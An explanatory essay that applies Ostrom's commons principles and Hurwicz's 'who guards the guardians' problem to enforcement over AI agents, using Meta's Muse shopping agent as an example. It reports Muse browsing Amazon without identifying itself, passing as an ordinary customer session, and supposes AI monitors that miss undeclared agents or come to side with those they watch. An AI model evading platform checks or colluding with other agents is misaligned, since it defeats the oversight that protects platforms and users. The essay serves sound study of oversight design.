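# Nested and Polycentric Enforcement for AI Agents, and Who Monitors the Monitors

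## What are nested and polycentric enforcement, and why must monitors be watched?

Nested and polycentric enforcement are two ways of dividing the work of making people keep rules. In nested enforcement, local bodies deal with most breaches, and wider bodies support them, hear appeals and check on them. In polycentric enforcement, several bodies share the work and decide independently of one another, with or without a common superior. Political scientists developed both ideas from the 1960s on, in studies of American city governments and of fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In 2026, several papers applied parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools on behalf of a person or organisation. Both arrangements depend on monitors, which are people, bodies or AI systems whose task is to observe others' conduct and report breaches. Monitors can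 be idle, mistaken or corrupt, so someone has to watch them too.

For example, Meta's AI agent Muse, released in the United States in September 2026, browses shops and buys things for its users. Amazon blocked it from its store on the night of 20 September, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a snippet of text in its web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, and Muse did not do so. Meta had told users that Muse's browsing would appear as their own activity. Amazon's servers recorded an ordinary customer session, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). The article adds that Amazon's file of programs it turns away listed 99, but Amazon could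 not add Muse because Meta had published no label for it.

The developer is the company that trains the model behind an agent, the operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, and the platform is the shared service where agents from many operators meet. Here Meta is both developer and operator, and Amazon is the platform. The agreement that Amazon invoked does not bind Meta in either role, because it is a contract with the shopper who holds the account. In August, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that the shopper, not the agent's vendor, accesses the site.

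Suppose a marketplace uses an AI monitor, an AI system that watches other AI systems and reports or blocks what they do, to spot undeclared agents. The monitor lets one through. The shopper gets the goods and the seller gets the money, so neither complains, and the log lists the agent as a normal customer. The marketplace has rules for shoppers and agents but has not assigned anyone to check the monitor, so the lapse could go on for months.

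Platforms are settling their rules while traffic from outside assistants is still tiny. Uber completed four rides ordered through such assistants in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta* (2026), and DoorDash counted several hundred such orders, compared with 993 million orders of all kinds in its latest quarter.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

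People who share water, fish or timber have faced a similar problem for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied how they handle it. She focused on common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and leave less for others when one person takes from them. She called anyone who takes from such a resource an appropriator, whether herder, fisher or irrigator. Her examples range from fishing grounds and canals to parking garages and mainframe computers. A marketplace fits the definition only in part, because a company owns it and can lock people out, but its goods can run short in the same way. Infobae describes how a user could have Muse repeatedly add items to the cart at The RealReal, a designer resale site, keeping them from other buyers.

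Ostrom compared communities whose arrangements had lasted, some for centuries, with others whose arrangements had failed. In her Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010), she recalls that she had hoped to find particular rules behind success, but the rules differed too much from place to place. The lasting cases shared broader regularities, which she called design principles. Of the eight she listed, the fourth, fifth and eighth bear most directly on enforcement.

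Under the fourth principle, monitors actively audit both the resource and the conduct of the appropriators, and are either appropriators themselves or accountable to them. Ostrom explains in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) that in some communities everyone takes a turn at monitoring, while in others the users pay monitors out of a common fund. She restates the principle a little more weakly there, describing monitors as "at least partially accountable" to the users.

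The fifth principle covers sanctions, the penalties for breaking a rule. They range from a token fine to banishment, starting small and rising with the seriousness and circumstances of the offence and, in the later wording, with repetition. The small first fines puzzled Ostrom. She had studied the police for 15 years and knew the economists' argument that the expected penalty must outweigh the gain from a crime even when the odds of detection are low, yet many of the first fines she found were too small to change anyone's calculation. Her explanation is that a first fine mostly carries information. The offender learns that people noticed and would probably notice other offenders too, and everyone else learns that the rule still holds. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule in an emergency might only breed resentment.

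*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together, borrows this ladder of sanctions. It starts with warnings, then limits an agent's rate of activity, suspends its privileges, and finally bans it, with notice to the operator for the more severe sanctions. Because agents may keep no memory between sessions and lose little from a damaged reputation, deterrence alone is not enough, and the sanctions also have to restrict by technical means what an agent can do.

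Ostrom's eighth principle applies to resources that are parts of larger systems. Use, upkeep, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution are organised in several layers. Farmers on a small side canal have different problems from the larger group that shares the canal feeding it, and the main diversion works raise other problems. Ostrom thought that a system with rules at one level but not the others was incomplete and might not last. The remaining five principles call for clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local conditions, a say for most users in changing the rules, quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts, and a government that leaves users free to organise.

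Ostrom called her list of principles speculative in 1990, and she had not picked her cases at random. By 2009 the graduate student Michael Cox had coded 33 studies by other scholars, of which 24 supported the principles at least moderately and five counted against them. Cox and two colleagues also reviewed over 100 studies in a paper that Ostrom cites in her Nobel lecture. Two-thirds of those studies confirmed that robust systems meet most of the principles and that failed ones do not. Both reviews tested the principles as a set, so they do not show what accountable monitors or layers contribute by themselves.

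### Layers and independent centres

Irrigation canals offer an example of nested enforcement. If a farmer opens his gate out of turn, his neighbours on the side canal fine him. If he disputes the fine, or if the quarrel is really between two side canals, the case goes up to the body that runs the main canal, and from there perhaps to a court. Irrigators in parts of Spain have three or four such levels.

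The polycentric idea comes from the study of city government. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued against reformers who saw the many overlapping governments of a metropolitan area as chaos and wanted to merge them into one. They used "polycentric" for an arrangement with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. They treated whether such centres form a working system as an empirical question. The centres might do so if they took account of each other as competitors, entered into contracts and joint undertakings, or could turn to some central mechanism to resolve conflicts.

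In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) gives policing as an example of a polycentric system, noting that the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the services of state and local police. He contrasts this with a monocentric system, in which a single office holds the final monopoly on the legitimate use of force. He traces the word "polycentric" to Michael Polanyi and concedes that the 1961 paper neglected Polanyi's emphasis on a general system of rules within which the independent bodies adjust to one another.

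Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the reformers' view on police departments. They found no case where a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas benefited from having only a few suppliers of radio communication and crime laboratories, so the best number of centres seems to depend on the task.

Enforcement is nested when one body can review another's decisions, and polycentric when several bodies can each decide without asking the others. A company whose head office can overrule every branch is nested but has only one centre, while sovereign states that patrol a shared sea with no common court are polycentric but not nested. Many systems are both, including the shops that Muse visits. Infobae reports that Amazon keeps outside agents out altogether, Target lets them in on some occasions, and Shopify has opened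 a catalogue of a billion listings to them. eBay's user agreement, as quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, bans "buy-for-me agents" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Each company set its own policy, but all of them are subject to American courts, and a single Ninth Circuit ruling made the federal anti-hacking statute a much weaker tool for Amazon.

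### The monitor as a problem of its own

In the second chapter of her 1990 book, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Elinor Ostrom expresses a farmer's temptation to break a rule as an inequality. Let C be what he gains by complying, B what he gains by breaking the rule, and S the sanction. If a breach is sure to be detected, he does better to comply when C > B − S. If it is detected only with probability p, the condition becomes C > B − pS, or pS > B − C. If stealing water is worth 100 more than waiting and the fine is 400, the monitor has to catch more than one theft in four. If the monitor never looks, p is zero and no fine is large enough to deter theft. Ostrom remarks that external coercion is at times "a sleight-of-hand solution", because the theorist who assumes it does not explain what motivates the enforcer to monitor and punish.

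Detection also matters to people who don't want to steal. In Ostrom's account, people who use a shared resource follow the rules on condition that most others do, and they learn whether others comply through monitoring. When a monitor fails, thieves go unpunished and honest users are misinformed about whether others are complying. This is worse where fines are too small to deter theft by themselves, as they were in Ostrom's cases.

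Watching others takes effort, and the watcher gets little of the benefit. Jon Elster, whom Ostrom quotes, pointed out that punishment has the same problem. The burden falls on the punisher while the gain spreads over the whole group, so each member does better to leave it to someone else. Rewarding those who punish raises the problem again, since someone has to provide the reward, and whether this regress ever ends is the old puzzle of who guards the guardians. Good rules can make monitoring easier. Where irrigators take water in rotation, the next in line is already nearby waiting for his turn, so he can watch with little extra effort. People also punish more than the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes in her Nobel lecture, players in a game about a shared resource could pay a fee to fine one another, and they did so enough to substantially reduce their net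 returns. Players who talked first and chose to adopt their own sanctioning system reached 90 percent of the best possible return, after fines.

A monitor's reports are hard to check, and an empty report is the hardest. A guard who reports nothing may have had nothing to report, been asleep, or seen a violation and let it go, as inspectors in one Japanese village did out of sympathy during the depression of the 1930s. Outsiders similarly cannot tell whether eBay missed or tolerated Meta's AI agent, Muse, in 2026. eBay's agreement barred automated tools that lacked its permission, yet one Muse user received a daily digest of watches for sale there for several weeks before the access stopped. eBay's spokesperson declined to comment on whether the company had recently introduced new limits (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*).

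Monitors can also be bribed. An offender who faces a fine of 400 would pay up to 400 to prevent a report, and a guard on a fixed wage loses nothing by taking the money unless someone might find out. Choosing monitors from among the resource's users does not remove the conflict of interest, because a guard with a dry field has reason to steal water too. Ostrom's long-lived communities made their guards easy to dismiss and kept watching them.

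It is not yet clear how much of this applies to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) translates monitoring into transparency and auditability, covering the origin of data, the behaviour of models, and the use of computing power and energy. *Governance by Design* (2026) maps Ostrom's eight principles onto sixteen governance functions for societies of AI agents, using a scheme modelled on Talcott Parsons's sociology, and finds that the principles cover eight of the functions. Such mappings show where a principle would fit, but not whether it would work there. Ostrom limited her study to situations in which users could substantially harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders, whereas an AI agent's misconduct may well harm people who never use the platform. Her monitors were also mostly neighbours who had reputations to lose.

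It is unclear whether layered enforcement by developers, operators, platforms and governments can work on AI agents. It is also unclear how well it would work when the monitors are AI systems. Unlike human monitors, they do not tire, but they may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, or come to side with them.

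## How do communities that share a resource layer enforcement and hold their monitors to account?

Most of the evidence on keeping monitors honest comes from farmers, villagers and water companies that set up their own enforcement. Ostrom describes several of these groups in *Governing the Commons*. Her accounts of Spain, the Philippines and Japan rest on other scholars' fieldwork and archive studies. She and Louis Weschler studied the Californian water users firsthand, attending their meetings and reading their internal memos.

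### Irrigation canals in eastern Spain

Near Valencia, eight main canals bring water from the River Turia to about 16,000 hectares of farmland, where most farms are smaller than a hectare. As Ostrom described it in 1990, the farmers on seven of these canals run their own irrigation communities. Every two or three years they elect a head for their canal, the syndic, who must own and farm land there. He appoints guards and ditch-riders to patrol the canal, and the farmers pay them. He also levies fines, settles disputes over water and, in a long drought, decides how long each farmer can take water. A committee of farmers from all parts of the canal advises him.

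A farmer with a complaint against a guard, a syndic or another farmer takes it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside a door of Valencia Cathedral. The syndics are the judges, but the one whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. There are no lawyers, so the presiding officer questions the people involved in front of a crowd, and the court decides at once under the rules of that canal. If a syndic gives his cousin extra water, the neighbour who lost out can bring the case within about a week to judges who draw their water from other canals.

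Murcia, farther south, has about 30 irrigation communities, too many for all their syndics to sit together as judges. At the start of each year, officials put the names of all syndics and inspectors into two bowls, and every month they draw a new court of five syndics and two inspectors. Anyone who wanted to win over the judges would not know whom to approach until the draw.

Books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, survive for two years of the fifteenth century. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom used these figures to estimate how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households had perhaps 25 chances each to steal in a year, so the some 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8 percent of 25,000 opportunities. Even if the guards caught only one thief in four, the true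 rate would be just over 3 percent. But the estimate relies heavily on the guards' own reports, and a guard who took a bribe to ignore a theft would not have recorded it.

The historian Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that the account of the Spanish case by Glick, Ostrom and the political scientist Arthur Maass needs updating.

### Irrigation societies in the Philippines

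Farmers in Ilocos Norte, a province in the northern Philippines, run irrigation societies called zanjeras. Landless tenants founded some of them, building a canal in return for the right to farm part of the land it watered. The members elect a leader, a secretary, a treasurer and a cook, and compensate them with land. The officers' plots lie at the tail end of the canal, where the water arrives last, so if the leader lets farmers upstream take too much, his own crop suffers. Each ordinary member has one plot in every section, and so farms both near the upper end of the canal and near the tail.

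Nine of these societies share a dam on the Bacarra-Vintar River. It is about 100 metres long and made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. Floods destroy it every year, sometimes three or four times. The heads of the nine societies form a board, which decides when to rebuild. The builders divide the dam into seven sections, one for each work team, so every team can see whether the others are keeping up. Robert Siy, who studied the federation, calculated that the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour in 1980. Members missed, on average, just over two of those days, although the work is exhausting and sometimes dangerous. Five of the societies collected every fine for absence, and only one had serious trouble collecting.

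In very dry periods, the societies let the whole flow pass to those downstream for several nights. The downstream farmers send teams up the canal to close the other societies' gates, and some stay to guard the gates, so the guards are people who would lose water if one were reopened. However, each society manages its own finances and internal affairs. Ostrom mentions no appeal to the federation for members in dispute with their officers, and their main remedy is to elect someone else.

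### Village guards in Japan

Japanese villages have managed common forests and mountain meadows for centuries. The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three villages that kept their mountain closed for most of the year, so anyone a guard met there during the closure was plainly breaking the rules. Most villages hired guards, known as detectives, who rode out every day in pairs. In some places this was a prestigious job for a young man, while in others all eligible men took turns. One village had no guards and let anyone report a breach.

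The guards could demand cash and sake from the people they caught, and keep both. The village separately kept the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. To an outsider, the guards' share looks much like a bribe, and a guard could presumably have asked for more sake in return for silence. The guards rode in pairs, which made this harder because both had to keep the secret.

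A former guard in Hirano told McKean that he once found thirty people on the closed mountain, among them the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetable plots, and they believed the village headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. They were still penalized, but with a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake.

In another village, Shiwa, the farmers who guarded the irrigation dikes were as tempted as everyone else to break them during a severe drought. All the adult men then joined the patrols and watched one another every night until the emergency was over. So the village as a whole was the layer of enforcement above the guards. It could also ostracise or banish persistent offenders, and according to Ostrom no outside authority took part in daily enforcement.

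### Groundwater basins in California

Groundwater users in Los Angeles cannot see how much their neighbours pump. They draw from basins, which are layers of sand and gravel that store rainwater. In 1985, pumping an acre-foot (enough to cover an acre one foot deep) cost about $134, while imported water cost $240. But if companies and towns pump more than rain replaces, the sand and gravel can compact and hold less water, and seawater seeps into basins near the coast. For decades, state law encouraged them to pump anyway, because they had to use water continuously to secure a right to it, and lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

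In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the other users of the small Raymond Basin, from which it took as much water as all of them combined. A state agency investigated for the court and found that users were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could supply 21,900. A judge would decide who should cut back if the users could not agree. Within six months, all but two had signed an agreement to share the reduction in proportion to their past use. A judge approved it in 1944 and appointed the agency as watermaster, an official monitor. Users of the larger West Basin and Central Basin later reached similar settlements.

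Each user reports how much it has pumped, and the watermaster checks the meters and publishes everyone's figures once a year. Several agencies cross-check the figures. Users learn from the published list what a Spanish farmer learns by standing next to the canal. Any user with a water right can take an offender to court, but the watermaster does not. One of its officials explained in 1960 that it wanted to stay neutral to keep the users' cooperation. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share of West Basin for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the company, which soon complied.

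The users pay two-thirds of the watermaster's budget and the state pays the rest. In 1985, monitoring cost $3.00 per acre-foot in Raymond Basin and $2.40 in West Basin, far less than the $100-plus saved on imported water. The users can ask the court to appoint another watermaster but cannot dismiss one themselves, so a company that dislikes a report about itself would have to persuade a judge to make the change.

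Publicity and persuasion did not work on everyone. An interim agreement in West Basin bound only those who signed it, and the city of Hawthorne refused to sign. By 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet more than its allotted share, which saved it at least $100,000 but harmed its neighbours' water levels. The other users sent envoys and gave Hawthorne's mayor a seat on their association's executive committee, without success. In 1961 a court made the limits binding on all users. Hawthorne appealed, lost and cut back. Ostrom counted a combined 107 years of water use under the three agreements and called the level of violations insignificant.

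The watermaster could enforce only the limits that the users had negotiated, and in West Basin these were generous. The state agency put the basin's safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year, but the final judgment gave the users rights to 64,065. The users then had to find other water to refill the basin.

### What keeps the monitors honest

In all four cases, the people who depend on the resource have some hold over the monitor:

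| Case | Who monitors | Who pays | Who can remove the monitor | Who steps in next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia's canals | Guards, the syndic and waiting farmers | Farmers | The syndic removes guards, and farmers vote out the syndic | The Thursday water court |
| Bacarra-Vintar societies | Elected officers and rival work teams | Members, who give officers the use of land | Members, by election | The federation, for the dam and shared water only |
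| Japanese villages | Hired or rotating guards, or any villager | The village and the offenders | The village | All the adult villagers |
| Californian basins | Court-appointed watermaster | Users two-thirds, the state one-third | The court, at users' request | The court |

A monitor who depends on the resource suffers when others overuse it. Valencia's farmers therefore require their syndic to farm on the canal, and the Philippine societies go further by giving officers land at the tail end. Coleman and Steed found a similar pattern among ordinary users in a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which Ostrom cites in her chapter for Ingram and Hong. Local people with a recognised right to harvest from a forest were more likely to monitor one another, and the forests they monitored were in better condition.

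It also helps if neighbours can see the monitor at work. Paul Trawick studied a Peruvian community that irrigates one block of fields at a time. Everyone knows the order, and the owners of adjoining fields are usually out on the same day, preparing their land or waiting for their turn. They notice at once if an official skips someone or gives a friend too much. This partly solves the problem of the guard who reports nothing, because his neighbours watch the same water and can judge whether there was anything to report.

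In Alicante, on the Spanish coast, records help hold the monitors to account. Farmers buy scrip, slips of paper worth anywhere from a third of a minute to an hour of water. Only the ditch-riders may open and close the gates. One employee accounts for the water until it reaches a ditch-rider, who must then hand in a report of what he delivered and scrip for the same amount. If he gives a friend ten extra minutes, he will be ten minutes short of scrip. The irrigation community also posts a list outside a tavern showing how much water each farmer received, and who bought how much at auction and at what price.

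Some communities pay their monitors from fines. In Castellón, the syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got one-third. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined farmers for sending too many cows to the common pasture kept half. Such rewards give monitors a reason to look for breaches, but also to invent them. One farmer in Castellón accused others of theft five times in 1486 and faced 13 accusations himself, mostly in a feud between two families. Glick found few cases like this. The fines were usually a few pennies at most, so a false charge would have earned little.

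A village that Ostrom visited in Nepal in the 1990s had another safeguard against spiteful accusers. If a farmer ignored a verbal warning about water or maintenance, three adult members of the irrigation system had to agree before they could take one of his cows. They put it in an enclosure in the middle of the village, where everyone knew whose cow it was, and the village council gave out its milk until the owner paid a modest fee.

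The rewards for monitoring are small, but monitors would have reason to look even if no one paid them because, Ostrom argues, they learn something useful to themselves. Users comply on condition that others do, so a farmer who finds no thieves learns that he can safely go on taking only his share. If he finds the same people stealing repeatedly, he can press for heavier penalties or reconsider his own restraint. Earlier theorists had overlooked the value of this information and treated a patrol that found no offenders as a pure loss to the person who made it.

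Each community used several of these safeguards together. Ostrom thought that when one failed to stop a breach, the others kept that breach from leading to many more. The overlap also makes it hard to tell which safeguard was effective. Ostrom also selected her lasting cases for their longevity, and communities with equally accountable monitors might have failed without anyone writing about them.

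### Tests of accountable monitoring

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers failures as well as successes across 91 studies, and considers Ostrom's principles one by one. It is the published version of the large review she cited in her Nobel lecture. From the detailed studies, Cox and colleagues drew 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource. For each case, they recorded whether the community had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the original author's account was unclear.

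They split the monitoring principle in two to separate whether a community has monitors from whether those monitors are accountable. The table gives the number of cases for the principles closest to enforcement. Phi measures how strongly a principle is associated with success, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it | Phi |
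|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are present and active | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Sanctions rise with the offence | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Conflicts can go to a quick, cheap forum | 26 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Activities are nested in several layers | 27 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 0.26 |

Of all the principles, having accountable monitors was the most strongly associated with success. Of the 28 communities with accountable monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without them. Simply having active monitors was a weaker sign of success, since ten of the 42 communities that had them failed.

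These figures probably overstate the effect. Only 38 of the 77 cases had enough information on accountability, and an author who wants to explain a failure may be more likely to mention that the guards answered to no one. Cox and colleagues also took each case's outcome and its explanation from the same account. All three authors worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom had led much of this research, and she commented on their manuscript.

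The figures also don't settle what causes what. In one of the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed, Agrawal and Chhatre compared 95 community-managed forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in poor condition. In an earlier study of Himalayan forests, Agrawal and Yadama found the opposite, that forests were in better condition the more months a community employed a guard. In a sample of 48 irrigation systems, Bardhan found more cooperation in those with a guard.

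Gautam and Shivakoti compared two forests in Nepal whose guards answered to different people. In Jyalachitti, every household helped pay two guards, and the users supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much wood from Dhulikhel's forest, while Jyalachitti's was growing back. But the forests differed in more than accountability. Ostrom notes in discussing the same study that Jyalachitti's users also made their own rules and had better ways to resolve conflicts, while political divisions had weakened Dhulikhel's users.

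Singleton and Taylor raised a broader objection, which Cox and colleagues also discuss. They argued that Ostrom's successful groups were able to meet her principles because they were communities of people who were vulnerable to one another. If so, the same rules might do little for a group of strangers. The Californian basins are some evidence against this view, since their users included oil companies and rival cities. However, those users had the backing of a court, which the Japanese villagers did not need for daily enforcement.

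Randomised trials can test whether monitoring itself makes a difference. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) combined coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers chose 400 communities at random to receive help setting up monitoring by their own members, and collected data in 347 others for comparison. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring over a year. Use of the shared resource fell, and users knew more about its management and were more satisfied with it. EGAP, the research network that coordinated the trials, describes the reduction in use as significant in its brief of the same title, but the effects were modest.

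The researchers assigned communities at random, so the villages with monitors are unlikely to have simply been better run to begin with. But the trials compared community monitoring with whatever the other communities already did, so they did not test whether monitors who answer to users do better than monitors who answer to someone else. There is therefore experimental evidence that community monitoring helps, but the evidence that accountability makes monitors better still comes mainly from case studies. The trials also lasted only a year, which is short compared with the centuries that Valencia's court has lasted and leaves little time for monitors to grow lazy or befriend offenders.

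### When outsiders or local elites take control

Outside enforcement can weaken people's own restraint, an effect economists call crowding out. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran an experiment with villagers in rural Colombia. Each player decided how much time to spend gathering firewood, knowing that in the game heavy gathering would erode the soil and spoil everyone's water. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others faced a government quota, with a small chance of inspection and a fine for exceeding it. Under the quota, villagers' choices moved closer to pure self-interest, and they did worse than the groups that talked. Standard theory had predicted that even this weak enforcement would leave the villagers better off.

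This makes sense if people comply partly because they want to do their share. In Ostrom's inequality, a villager complies when C + pS > B, where C is his gain from complying and includes the satisfaction of doing his share. A fine (S) of 100 with a one-in-twenty chance of detection (p) adds only 5 to the left-hand side. If the quota also leads him to think of the forest as the government's business, and C falls by 10, he is less likely to comply than before.

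The fines in medieval Castellón were tiny too, but most farmers obeyed the rules. One difference is that they ran a real risk of being caught. Ostrom estimated that about a third of them encountered a guard in a given year. They had also inherited or made the rules themselves, so a fine came from neighbours who expected them to do their part.

Similar trouble has occurred outside the laboratory. Ostrom writes in Ingram and Hong that governments have often overlooked indigenous peoples' unwritten rules and imposed central ones in the name of conservation, sometimes speeding up the destruction the new rules were meant to prevent. In Dhulikhel, the municipality banned all harvesting from the forest, although villagers had traditionally been free to gather leaves for animal bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. Few complied, and monitoring was ineffective. The villagers may have broken the rule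 simply because they needed the leaves, so this is not quite the same as crowding out.

Under local control, an elite in some communities makes most of the rules and keeps most of the benefits. Cox and colleagues also found critics who described village assemblies that existed in name but had been taken over by powerful residents or outside officials. This evidence is mostly about who makes the rules, and less about who controls the guards. But even an honest guard mainly serves a few families if they write the rules he enforces.

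Even Ostrom's successful cases were not equally democratic. In Alicante, a farmer needed 1.2 hectares of land to vote for the executive commission, which employed the ditch-riders, and 3.6 hectares to serve on it. The ditch-riders answered to the users, but 63 percent of the farms were smaller than one hectare, and their owners had no say in choosing the commission unless they also held other land.

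Outside help can therefore be necessary as well as harmful. DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah (2025), in *The State-reinforced self-governance framework*, argue that governments have options between controlling communities and leaving them alone. They can authorise, require or fund self-government by the people affected, and supervise it without taking it over. The same powers can also obstruct self-government. The idea goes back to Sarker's study of Japanese irrigation, where several levels of government enabled farmers to run increasingly large systems themselves. DeCaro and others later examined six American river basins that had trouble adapting to new conditions, and linked the trouble to laws that left key groups without enough authority, responsibility or resources to act.

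The Californian basins fit this description well. The state investigated the water supply, paid a third of the cost of monitoring and gave the agreement legal force, but the users negotiated their own shares. The six-country trials also fit it, since outsiders started the monitoring and communities carried it out. In Costa Rica, according to UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), the monitors had outside support and were given technology for the work. Players under the Colombian quota, by contrast, had not chosen the rule and were rarely inspected. Still, DeCaro and colleagues use case studies to illustrate their framework, and these do not show that state-supported communities generally do better than others.

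### The thinner evidence on nesting

The evidence for adding layers above the community is weaker than the evidence for monitoring. In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, nesting had the weakest association with success of any principle, and it was the only one that missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Of the 40 communities with several layers, 27 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 without them.

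The principle is also so broad that a federation would count as nested if all it did was rebuild a dam, even if no higher body ever reviewed a guard's conduct. Cox and colleagues suggest widening it further to include links between neighbouring groups as well as links to governments. Their closest test of an appeals layer is the principle on conflict resolution, which covers disputes between users and officials. That principle scored higher, with a phi of 0.43, but a village elder who settles quarrels satisfies it as well as a court does.

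A higher layer is for situations where local monitors could do their job perfectly and still fail to protect the resource. Overgrazing was rare in the Swiss Alps, but one situation in which it occurred was when several villages used the same pasture without common rules. West Basin's users had a similar problem with Central Basin next door. They feared that continued heavy pumping there would undo their own savings, so they pressed its users to form an association and negotiate limits too.

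Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, studied a community that lacked such support. Fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California set up marine reserves and enforced their own rules, and the stocks recovered quickly. As news of the recovery spread along the coast, outsiders came to poach. The local fishers had no effective way to keep them out and began to break their own rules too. This is a single case, but the study follows the order of events closely. The local rules worked until outsiders came whom the local monitors had no power to punish.

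None of this shows how many layers a system needs or how to divide the work among them. Graham Marshall, whom Ostrom cites in Ingram and Hong, recommends giving each task to the lowest level that can do it satisfactorily. Under that rule, the farmers on a canal would manage water turns, and a joint body would handle disputes between canals. The rule would not protect the farmers from a higher body that wanted more control. Alicante's irrigators built the Tibi Dam in 1594, but the Crown took it over in 1739 and held it for a century. The irrigators got it back in 1840 and won the right to choose the officers who ran it 25 years later.

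## Does watching the monitors require an endless chain of monitors?

If a guard needs a watcher, the watcher may need one too, and so on. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traced this worry to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because husbands couldn't trust the guards either. About five centuries before Juvenal, a character in Plato's *Republic* called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

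Hurwicz arranges Juvenal's guardians in levels. The lowest level guards the wives, the next level guards those guards, and every level needs another above it to guard it. This seems to rule out enforcement, he writes, "since an infinity of guardians is not usually available." One guardian can watch several others, but the guardians may still not have enough time to watch everyone.

Economists had often avoided the problem by assuming that people choose only among the moves that the rules allow. Hurwicz disagreed with those who argued that a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing only his own move, needs no enforcement. A chess player with no better legal move may still gain by removing a piece while his opponent looks away. Hurwicz therefore analysed what he called the true game, which includes illegal moves, and counted rules as successfully enforced when illegal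 moves are less attractive than legal ones. Guardians are also players in this game, and their illegal moves include sleeping on duty and taking bribes.

### Hurwicz's ways out

Hurwicz noticed that many rules hold up fairly well in practice, so something must stop the regress. Some rules need no guardian. For example, a parking lot can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. For the rest, he suggested several ways a finite number of guardians could be enough.

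A guardian may simply want the rules kept. Hurwicz calls such people intervenors. Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in the guardians below them. His example is judges who honestly try to apply what they believe the constitution says. He thought intervenors might be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. If an intervenor is at the top, no one needs to watch him. But intervenors are hard to recognise, because corrupt candidates have every reason to seem honest, and once a candidate is in office, only someone who watches him can tell whether he is honest.

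Elections can discipline monitors without depending on anyone's virtue. Suppose that police officers take bribes and their supervisors ignore it. If the supervisors are elected, citizens who suffer from the crime can vote them out, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the officers honest. The chain of monitors can end with the citizens because they are the people the police protect. Valencia's farmers have similar power over their syndic.

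Large electorates have more trouble using this power because it is hard for many voters to coordinate, as Mishra (2004) notes in *Corruption*, a review of the economic literature. In a model by Roger Myerson, some electoral rules can let corrupt candidates win even though voters prefer honest ones. Politicians can also use money from interest groups to sway poorly informed voters. In a cross-country study by Daniel Treisman, a country's current level of democracy had no significant effect on how corrupt people perceived it to be, although countries with a long democratic history were seen as less corrupt. Voters also have to notice that something is wrong, and some lapses, such as a marketplace's failure to spot undeclared AI agents, leave no one with a reason to complain.

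The guards could also watch one another. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are enough to give everyone a watcher. Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must make people truthful, but this assumes most of what the circle was supposed to achieve. Suppose guard 1 steals some gold and guard 2 sees him. Guard 1 can offer guard 2 half of it to stay silent. Guard 3 should then report guard 2, but guard 1 can promise not to report guard 3 for looking away.

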